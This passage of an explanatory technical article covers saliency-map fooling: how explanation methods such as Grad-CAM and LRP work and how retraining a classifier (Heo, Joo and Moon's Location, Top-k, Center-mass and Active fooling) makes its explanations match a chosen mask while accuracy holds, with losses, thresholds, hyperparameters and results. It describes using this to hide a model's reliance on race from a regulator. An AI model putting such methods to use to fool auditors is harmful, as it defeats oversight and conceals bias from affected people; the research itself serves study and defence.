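# Saliency fooling: making a neural network's explanation match a chosen mask

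## What is a saliency map, and what counts as fooling it?

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows how important each part of an input is to a neural network's prediction. If a network labels a photograph "elephant", the bright areas of the map mark the pixels that mattered most to that label. Engineers use saliency maps to debug models, and a doctor or an auditor may use one to check whether a prediction is based on relevant parts of the input.

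Saliency fooling means deliberately changing a saliency map while keeping the prediction the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that extra training can make an image classifier's saliency maps highlight a region picked in advance, with little loss of accuracy. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, produced chosen maps by altering only the image, with changes a viewer can hardly see. Heo and colleagues describe how a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race could hide this from a regulator by changing the saliency map instead of fixing the model.

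### Scores, softmax and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns one number for each class it can recognise. These output numbers are the class scores, or logits. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$; the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Scores can be any real numbers, so most classifiers end with a softmax, which converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

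$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The network computes the scores from the image through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Many fooling experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

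Explanation methods, which compute a saliency map from a model and an input, usually start from the score rather than the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score to search for images that a network would rate highly for one class, because a class can gain probability merely when the scores of other classes fall. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an input which adds the same amount to every score has no effect on the softmax, since the common factor cancels. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities but different scores.

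The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to the input, $\partial S_c/\partial x$, has $d$ entries, each giving the rate at which the score changes as one number in the image increases and the others stay fixed. In a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the gradient equals the weight vector $w_c$ for every image, and a large weight marks an influential pixel. Deep networks are highly nonlinear, but near a given image $x_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at $x_0$.

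### Six explanation methods

The simplest method displays the input gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each slope and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ locate the pixel and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. One backward pass through the network computes the map. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed how the method can fail, using a network with a single ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The slope at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the network's only input gets no credit for the output.

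Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input value at that position, $x \odot \partial S_c/\partial x$. Shrikumar and colleagues interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. For a linear model, it is the exact contribution of each pixel. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a side effect of the multiplication with a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the ball's pixels are always 0 on the map, however much they mattered to the score.

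Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat slopes. The method adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often an all-black image, to the image being explained.

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The entries of the map add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, which is called completeness. In the one-ReLU example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the input receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. The map depends heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where a baseline of $(0,0)$ splits the credit evenly between the two inputs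 and a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$.

Smilkov and colleagues were concerned with the speckle in raw gradient maps. They found that the slope for a single pixel can swing sharply between images that look identical to a person, and they proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

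Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel value range worked well for them, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5 to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

Grad-CAM works from the inside of the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, whose neurons respond to things like object parts and still preserve their position in the image. The output of this layer is a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^1, A^2, \dots$ The method averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, uses the averages as weights, and sums the weighted grids:

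$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, so users enlarge it to lay it over the picture.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the last of the six, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). It shares out the score backwards through the network. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score, and each neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

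$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. If a neuron with relevance 6 has two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 4 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels sum to the score. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that for networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, this basic rule reduces to gradient times input if the denominator includes the bias. Studies of fooling mostly use modified rules. Dombrowski and colleagues, for instance, send relevance only along positive weights in every layer but the first.

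These methods measure different things, and their maps often disagree even without tampering. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. A test for fooling therefore has to compare maps from the same method.

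### The two conditions

An attack fools a saliency map when the prediction stays and the map changes. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, state both conditions for the two main kinds of attack. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights and biases $\theta$, and let $h(f_\theta, x)$ be its saliency map for input $x$. An input attack replaces $x$ with a similar input $x'$ and leaves the network alone:

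$$f_\theta(x') \approx f_\theta(x), \qquad h(f_\theta, x') \neq h(f_\theta, x)$$

A model attack replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'$ and leaves the inputs alone. The conditions now have to hold for every $x$ in the data:

$$f_{\theta'}(x) \approx f_\theta(x), \qquad h(f_{\theta'}, x) \neq h(f_\theta, x)$$

Input attacks use the same technique as adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the model's prediction wrong. In saliency fooling, the prediction must stay the same. The change must also be small, so *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) limits how far each pixel value can move to a fixed amount $\epsilon$. An input attacker has to compute a new change for each image but doesn't need access to change the weights. A model attacker changes the weights once, after which the network produces fooled maps even for images the attacker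 has never seen, but only someone who supplies or maintains the model can do this.

Researchers differ in how strictly they hold the prediction fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues require the top class to stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues keep all the outputs nearly constant. Heo and colleagues compare accuracy on a validation set of images kept out of training. This is looser than the formula above, because a network's accuracy can stay the same even if it gets different images right.

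Attacks also differ in how strictly they specify the change in the map. An untargeted attack can produce any sufficiently different map, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The target can be the saliency map of another picture, as when Dombrowski and colleagues gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, or it can be a target mask, a fixed pattern such as a frame around the edge of the image. Success in a targeted attack is stronger evidence of control, because random noise can scramble a map but will hardly ever turn it into a chosen picture. Heo and colleagues divide their attacks differently, into Passive fooling, which makes maps uninformative, and Active fooling, which makes them false. They class their Location fooling, which pulls every map toward one mask, as Passive, although it is targeted by the definition used here.

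### Measuring how far a map has moved

Most studies normalise saliency maps before comparing them, so that only relative importance counts. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. both rescale each map so that its entries sum to one. Without this step, an attacker could "change" a map by doubling every score, even though the picture would look the same.

For two maps $a$ and $b$ with $d$ entries each, the mean squared error is the average squared gap between corresponding entries:

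$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$$

It is zero for identical maps, and its size depends on the scale of the entries, so values from differently normalised maps are not comparable. The Pearson correlation removes the scale:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from $-1$ to 1 and reaches 1 when one map is a stretched or shifted copy of the other. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the pixels by importance. For example, the three-pixel maps $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$ have the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but their Pearson correlation is about 0.85 and their mean squared error is 0.045.

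None of these three takes account of where the pixels lie. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does, because it compares the maps window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

In each window, $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

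A low similarity score is weak evidence of fooling unless it is lower than the score that random noise produces. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 intensity levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, even though the overall shape of the maps did not change much.

### Three precursors

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed before the 2019 attacks that a saliency map can change while the network's predictions stay the same. It compared two networks that differ only in how they encode the image. The first was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second adds a constant image $m$ to every input and replaces each first-layer bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$, which cancels the shift in the first layer. The two networks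 have identical outputs and identical input gradients. Their gradient times input maps differ because $m$ enters the product, and their maps from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero differ too. Kindermans and colleagues then solved for the shift that would turn gradient times input into a chosen picture $\hat s$ for one digit, $m = \hat s / (\partial f/\partial x) - x$. They chose a drawing of a cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps of all three methods. This attack changes both the input and the biases, so it is neither purely an input attack nor purely a model attack. Normalising the data to remove the shift would defeat it for many of the methods.

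Ghorbani and colleagues altered the input image and left the network unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek credit them with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. Their procedure takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases a measure of change in the map, and returns the image that scores highest on that measure while keeping its original label. One version reduces the importance of the top pixels, and another shifts the map's centre of mass. On 512 ImageNet photographs, both changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb of the three methods tested. A third version concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses, and in a picture of a trailer truck it moved the focus to a cloud above the truck. The paper gives only examples of this version, with no average, because each image needs its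 own region. The study is therefore much better evidence that small changes to an image can disrupt a map than that an attacker can control what the map highlights.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when they should. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed, and so did its product with Grad-CAM. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result of the first test depended on whether the measure included the signs of the scores. With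 signs, the Spearman correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once, but with absolute values it did not. Researchers still run these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the layer-by-layer test to a more recent type of image network.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Heo and colleagues still fooled it. These results are compatible because the tests require a map to depend on the network's weights, and a model attack relies on that same dependence. Randomising the weights also ruins the predictions, so the tests don't show whether some other set of weights could keep the predictions and change the map.

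## How does the Heo, Joo and Moon algorithm fit a saliency map to a mask?

Heo, Joo and Moon start with a network that already classifies well. They add a term to its training loss that grows as its saliency maps differ more from the mask, then continue training the network's weights until the maps fit the mask.

### The objective function

A loss function gives a single number for how badly a network does on its training data, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for an image with correct label $y$ equals $-\log P_y(x)$. It is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Heo and colleagues minimise cross-entropy plus a penalty:

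$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta) + \lambda\, L_F(\theta)$$

$L_C$ is the cross-entropy on the training images, $L_F$ is the fooling penalty, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. For Location fooling, the penalty is

$$L_F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d_h}\left\|h_{y_i}(x_i;\theta) - m\right\|_2^2$$

where $h_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$ is the saliency map of image $x_i$ for its true class $y_i$, $d_h$ is the number of entries in the map and $m$ is the target mask. The attacker sets $m_j = 1$ where the map should be bright and $m_j = 0$ where it should be dark. The penalty is therefore the mean squared error between map and mask, averaged over $n$ images.

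One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images and compute the class scores.
2. Compute the cross-entropy from the scores and the labels.
3. Compute each image's saliency map for its true class.
4. Average the squared gaps between maps and mask, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the cross-entropy.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every weight, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

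Heo and colleagues repeated these steps on the ImageNet training set until the loss stopped improving. They started from publicly available weights for three standard image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

The penalty covers only the saliency map for the true class. When the model predicts correctly, a user who requests the map for the predicted class sees the kind of map the attacker trained the model to produce. When the prediction is wrong, the user sees the map for a class that the penalty did not cover on that image, although the fooling may still carry over to it.

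The cross-entropy term protects overall accuracy but doesn't hold each prediction fixed. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, replaced this term with one that ties the new network to the old one. If $S_\theta(x)$ is the list of class scores from the original network and $\theta'$ are the new weights, their loss is

$$\sum_i \left\|S_{\theta'}(x_i) - S_\theta(x_i)\right\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \left\|h(x_i;\theta') - h^t\right\|^2$$

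where $h^t$ is the target map, which in their experiments had the shape of the number 42, and $\gamma$ plays the role of $\lambda$. This version needs no labels. It also trains the new network to reproduce the old one's mistakes, which makes the swap harder to notice for anyone who compares the two networks' outputs image by image.

### Differentiating through a gradient

Step 5 needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight. For one image, the chain rule gives

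$$\frac{\partial L_F}{\partial \theta} = \frac{2}{d_h}\sum_j (h_j - m_j)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor, $\partial h_j/\partial\theta$, is unusual because the map already contains derivatives. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average of $\partial S_c/\partial A^k$, so this factor includes second derivatives of the form $\partial^2 S_c/\partial\theta\,\partial A^k$, which measure how the slope of the score changes with a network weight $\theta$.

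A network with one hidden neuron is small enough to work through by hand. Let its score be $S(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux) + b$, and let the saliency map be the slope of the score with respect to $x$. For positive $ux$, the slope is $vu$. If the mask entry is 0, the penalty is $(vu)^2$, and its derivatives are $2uv^2$ with respect to $u$ and $2u^2v$ with respect to $v$. At $u = 1$, $v = 2$, $b = 0$ and $x = 1$, the slope is 2, the penalty is 4, and the derivatives are 8 and 4. One gradient descent step on this penalty with a learning rate of 0.1 changes $u$ to 0.2 and $v$ to 1.6, which reduces the slope to 0.32.

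That step also cuts the score from 2 to 0.32, which could make the prediction wrong. The bias $b$ doesn't affect the slope, so raising it to 1.68 restores the score for this input without changing the map. In a real network, training uses both losses at once to adjust millions of weights, aiming to lower the penalty without raising the cross-entropy much.

The example also shows why ReLUs do not block the attack. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, so the second derivative of its score with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who changes the input needs this derivative, and so usually replaces the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. An attacker who changes the model differentiates once with respect to an activation and once with respect to a weight, and this mixed derivative is generally not zero, as the slope $vu$ shows.

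In practice, libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients by recording every operation and working backwards through the record. Heo and colleagues treat the backward pass that produces the Grad-CAM map as part of the forward computation, so the library records its operations too. A second backward pass then runs through all the recorded operations.

The same approach works for LRP, where the relevance at one layer is a function of that layer's activations, its weights and the relevance at the layer above. A weight above the layer where the map is taken can then influence the total loss by changing the class scores, by appearing directly in the rule that distributes relevance, and by changing the later activations that the rule uses.

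### Why the maps come from a late layer

Grad-CAM takes its map from the last convolutional layer by design. LRP usually continues down to the pixels, but Heo and colleagues stopped it at the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and at the last block of layers in ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They call this version LRP$_T$ and report that it was easier to manipulate than pixel-level LRP. According to an early draft, training on the late-layer map also fooled the pixel-level maps better.

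Heo, Joo and Moon don't explain this, but the size of the map probably matters. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, while the late-layer map of VGG19 has 196 cells. The target is much simpler at that resolution, and the second backward pass goes through fewer layers.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Heo and colleagues asked what successfully fooling LRP$_T$ implies for ordinary LRP. The paper's pictures partly answer this question. After Location fooling with LRP$_T$, the real objects had low or negative relevance in the pixel-level maps. This is plausible because LRP passes all relevance through the late layer before it reaches the pixels.

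Heo and colleagues also computed plain gradient maps at the late layer. They found these maps too noisy to train on, so they used them only to check whether fooling one explanation method affects another.

### The frame mask

For Location fooling, Heo and colleagues chose a mask that highlights the border of the picture, where there is usually little of interest. For a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, counted from zero, the entry in row $u$ and column $v$ is

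$$m_{uv} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \frac{H}{7} \le u < \frac{6H}{7} \text{ and } \frac{W}{7} \le v < \frac{6W}{7} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each side of the frame is one seventh as thick as the picture is wide. The frame covers $1 - (5/7)^2$ of the picture's area, or 49%. On VGG19's 14 by 14 map, it is two cells thick and covers 96 of the 196 cells.

Heo and colleagues report that other masks also work. A mask doesn't have to be a picture. Heo and colleagues trained an income classifier on census data, and its LRP scores gave high importance to race and sex. They then manipulated the network using a mask with zeros at those two features, and its LRP scores no longer revealed the bias.

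Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) reused the frame in *DiffGradCAM*. They trained networks with cross-entropy plus the mean squared error between the Grad-CAM map and a border mask, which is broadly the same objective as Heo and colleagues used. Their mask for DenseNet's 7 by 7 map has 28 bright cells, four more than the original frame would have at that size.

They chose a mask of 28 cells so that fooled maps would be about as spread out as genuine ones. They measured spread by entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is cell $j$'s share of the map's total. If $k$ cells are equally bright and the rest are dark, the entropy is $\ln k$. A frame of 24 cells therefore has an entropy of 3.18, and a mask of 28 cells has 3.33. Earlier work had found an average entropy of 3.35 in some networks trained with human guidance on which regions are relevant. An auditor who checks only whether maps are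 unusually concentrated or diffuse would then have little evidence of fooling.

### Putting the map on the mask's scale

The mask contains only zeros and ones, but raw saliency scores have no fixed range. One network's map might peak at 0.02 and another's at 30. Joo, Jeong and colleagues pointed out in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023) that attackers usually normalise both the map and the target for this reason. Heo, Joo and Moon all worked on that paper, although the remark is about attacks on the input.

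Joo and colleagues also proved that the distance between two gradients can mislead because it depends on their scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every class score and every gradient by $\alpha$, and therefore also the distance between the gradients at two nearby inputs. The predicted class and the normalised gradients stay the same.

The Location penalty would have a similar weakness if it used raw maps. Suppose a 7 by 7 map has a value of 10 in all 25 interior cells and 0 in the 24 frame cells. Its penalty is $(25 \times 10^2 + 24 \times 1^2)/49$, or about 51.5. If training only scales the map down, so that the interior cells fall to 0.1, the penalty drops to about 0.49, although the displayed picture stays the same.

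Two kinds of normalisation are common in this literature. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest entry and divides by the range, so that the darkest cell becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1:

$$\hat h_j = \frac{h_j - \min_k h_k}{\max_k h_k - \min_k h_k}$$

Piland and colleagues use it when they compare maps. Sum-to-one scaling is $\hat h_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$. Anders and colleagues use it after adding up the absolute values over the colour channels. If either step comes before the penalty, it becomes part of the computation that the attacker differentiates.

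The published formula for Location fooling has no scaling step, but the threshold for success gives some indirect evidence about the scale.

### An example on a 7 by 7 map

On a 7 by 7 map, the frame has 24 cells and the interior has 25. The table gives the Location penalty for several possible maps, with $\lambda$ left out and all values between 0 and 1.

| Map | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
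| Interior 1, frame 0 | $(24 + 25)/49$ | 1.00 |
| Central 3 by 3 block 1, rest 0 | $(24 + 9)/49$ | 0.67 |
| Blank | $24/49$ | 0.49 |
| Independent random values, uniform from 0 to 1 | average of $1/3$ per cell | 0.33 |
| 0.5 everywhere | $0.5^2$ | 0.25 |
| Frame 1, interior 0.5 | $25 \times 0.5^2/49$ | 0.13 |
| Frame 1, interior 0 | $0/49$ | 0.00 |

A map that highlights only the interior is wrong in every cell, so it has the highest possible penalty on this scale. An ordinary Grad-CAM map of an object in the middle of a photograph would resemble the second row. A blank map has a much lower penalty because it matches the 25 dark cells.

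Heo and colleagues count an image as fooled if this penalty is at most 0.2. They chose this threshold by eye, comparing the maps at different stages of training with the loss on held-out images. A map must favour the frame to pass, because even the best constant map, with $24/49$ in each cell, has a penalty of 0.25.

The frame doesn't have to stand out much, though. If all its cells are at 1, the interior can be as bright as 0.62, and 15 of the 24 frame cells at 1 are enough if the interior is at 0. Success under this rule is therefore weaker than an exact match to the mask, because a map can count as fooled while much of its importance remains on the object.

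How weak depends on the scaling. Suppose the raw map has 0.56 in every frame cell and 0.44 in every interior cell:

| Scaling | Frame cells | Interior cells | Penalty against the 0/1 mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Division by the largest entry | 1 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Min-max | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum to one | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.47 |

The same map passes easily under min-max scaling, passes narrowly without scaling and fails under the other two. Reproducing the attack requires knowing which scaling goes with the threshold.

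The 0.2 threshold is consistent with min-max scaling, with division by the largest entry, and with training raw values directly towards 0 and 1. It is not consistent with scaling the map to sum to one if the mask keeps its zeros and ones. The best such map puts $1/24$ in each frame cell and 0 elsewhere, and its penalty is $24 \times (23/24)^2/49$, about 0.45. This is above 0.2, so no map could count as fooled.

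Scaling the map to sum to one works if the target is scaled the same way. The rescaled frame has $1/24$ in each cell, and a map spread evenly over the interior has $1/25$ in each interior cell. The mean squared error between them is $1/600$, compared with 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the attacker would need a $\lambda$ about 600 times as large to give this mismatch the same weight against the cross-entropy. The $\gamma = 4$ used by Anders and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to the values of $\lambda$ in the 2019 paper. They also don't divide their squared distance by the number of pixels.

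### Top-k, Center-mass and Active fooling

Heo and colleagues defined three more penalties that can each replace $L_F$ in the same objective. Unlike location fooling, which needs only the mask, all three use the original network's saliency maps, so the attacker has to keep a copy of the original weights $\theta_0$.

Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the cells that used to matter most. Let $P_{i,k}(\theta_0)$ be the cells that ranked in the top $k$ per cent of the original map for image $i$. The penalty adds up their absolute scores in the new map:

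$$L_F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \in P_{i,k}(\theta_0)} \left|h_{y_i,j}(x_i;\theta)\right|$$

This attack is untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose where the importance goes. With raw maps, a network could lower the penalty by shrinking every value. If the map is scaled to sum to one, the penalty is the share of importance left on the cells that originally ranked highest. An image counts as fooled when this share is at most 0.3.

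Center-mass fooling shifts the map's centre of mass, an idea that Ghorbani and colleagues had already used in their input attack. For a map laid out in a line, the centre of mass is the average position weighted by importance:

$$C(h) = \frac{\sum_j j\,h_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

For an image, the same calculation gives a row and a column. The penalty is the distance between the new centre and the old one, with a minus sign so that minimising the loss makes the distance larger:

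$$L_F(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|C\big(h_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)\big) - C\big(h_{y_i}(x_i;\theta_0)\big)\right\|_1$$

The bars with subscript 1 mean the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two centres. Multiplying every entry of the map by the same positive number leaves $C$ unchanged, so dimming the whole map can't lower this penalty. Heo and colleagues count the fooling as successful if the distance divided by the length of the image's diagonal is at least 0.1. On a 7 by 7 map, moving the centre from the middle cell to a corner cell gives a distance of 6, which is 0.61 when divided by the diagonal of $7\sqrt{2}$. Moving it by one row or column gives 0.101, just above the threshold.

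Active fooling swaps the maps of two classes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, in images that contain both. The map for $c_1$ should come to match the original map for $c_2$, and the reverse:

$$L_F(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f}\frac{1}{d_h}\Big(\left\|h_{c_1}(x_i;\theta) - h_{c_2}(x_i;\theta_0)\right\|_2^2 + \left\|h_{c_2}(x_i;\theta) - h_{c_1}(x_i;\theta_0)\right\|_2^2\Big)$$

The target now differs for each image. Heo and colleagues built 1,300 composite pictures, each a 2 by 2 grid of two African elephant photographs and two fire engine photographs. They varied the arrangement so that the network could not learn fixed positions for the two maps. They used $n_f = 1{,}100$ of the pictures for training and the other 200 for evaluation. The cross-entropy term still used the ordinary ImageNet training set, which they regard as the key to keeping the network accurate.

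For $c_1$, the success measure for Active fooling is the Spearman correlation between the new $c_1$ map and the old $c_2$ map, minus the correlation between the new and old $c_1$ maps. It can range from $-2$ to 2, and the swap counts as successful at 0.5 or above. For example, a new $c_1$ map that has a correlation of 0.6 with the old $c_2$ map and 0 with the old $c_1$ map would score 0.6 and pass.

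The NeurIPS reviewer was not convinced that a grid of photographs and a single pair of classes matched the motivation of making a network's explanation highlight the wrong object in a scene. The reviewer suggested testing on real photographs that contain both objects. The formula would not need to change, since it requires only images in which both classes appear.

An early draft of the paper included another penalty, Uniform fooling, which spreads importance evenly over the whole map by maximising its entropy. The published version left it out. The Uniform fooling formula explicitly divides each absolute score by their sum, as entropy requires, while the Location formula in the same draft compares $h$ with the mask directly.

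Heo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\lambda$ separately for each combination of penalty, explanation method and network. Each cell below gives the learning rate in millionths, followed by $\lambda$.

| Penalty | Explanation method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP$_T$ | 1; 1 | 1; 4 | 2; 2 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 1; 1 | 2; 2 | 2; 2 |
| Top-k | LRP$_T$ | 0.5; 1 | 0.4; 1.5 | 1; 1 |
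| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 0.3; 0.4 | 0.3; 4 | 3; 6 |
| Center-mass | LRP$_T$ | 2; 0.25 | 0.6; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.25 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 1; 0.25 | 0.1; 1 | 2; 0.25 |
| Active | LRP$_T$ | 2; 2 | 3; 2 | 4; 15 |
| Active | Grad-CAM | 2; 2 | 1; 2 | 6; 15 |

Location fooling uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ or $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and a $\lambda$ between 1 and 4. Anders and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Such small steps suit an attack that must preserve the performance of an already well-trained network. Values of $\lambda$ are comparable only within the same penalty, because Location fooling averages over cells, Top-k fooling sums over them, and Center-mass fooling measures a distance in cells.

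## How often does the model attack succeed, and what does it cost in accuracy?

In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, Location fooling of Grad-CAM succeeded on 89.2% of test images for VGG19, 97.3% for ResNet50 and 81.8% for DenseNet121. ResNet50's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. Heo and colleagues measured the success rates on 10,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and the accuracy on all 50,000. These images were not used in training, so the attack also works on new images.

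The fooling success rate for a penalty is the share of images whose fooling loss meets that penalty's threshold. With 10,000 images, choosing different ones is unlikely to change the rate by more than about one percentage point. A second training run might change it more, but Heo and colleagues report only one figure for each combination of penalty, explanation method and network.

### Results for three penalties

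Each cell below gives the success rate, then the top-1 accuracy, both in per cent. The success rates are for the explanation method used to train the attack.

| Penalty | Explanation method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | | –; 72.4 | –; 76.1 | –; 74.4 |
| Location | LRP$_T$ | 87.5; 71.8 | 83.2; 73.0 | 26.6; 72.5 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2; 71.5 | 97.3; 74.2 | 81.8; 73.7 |
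| Top-k | LRP$_T$ | 96.3; 71.6 | 61.5; 73.7 | 53.8; 72.3 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0; 72.1 | 99.9; 74.7 | 98.3; 73.1 |
| Center-mass | LRP$_T$ | 99.9; 70.4 | 63.3; 73.4 | 51.9; 72.8 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0; 70.6 | 67.3; 74.7 | 72.7; 72.4 |

Seventeen of the 18 success rates are above 50%. The exception is Location fooling of LRP$_T$ on DenseNet121, at 26.6%. On ResNet50 and DenseNet121, Grad-CAM was easier to fool than LRP$_T$ with every penalty, and in five of the six cases fooling it also reduced accuracy less. This pattern does not hold on VGG19.

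Success rates for different penalties are not comparable because each penalty has its own threshold. The 99.9% for Top-k fooling on ResNet50 means that in nearly every map, the cells that had mattered most kept little of their importance. The 97.3% for Location fooling is more impressive because the importance had to move to a region chosen in advance.

### The cost in accuracy

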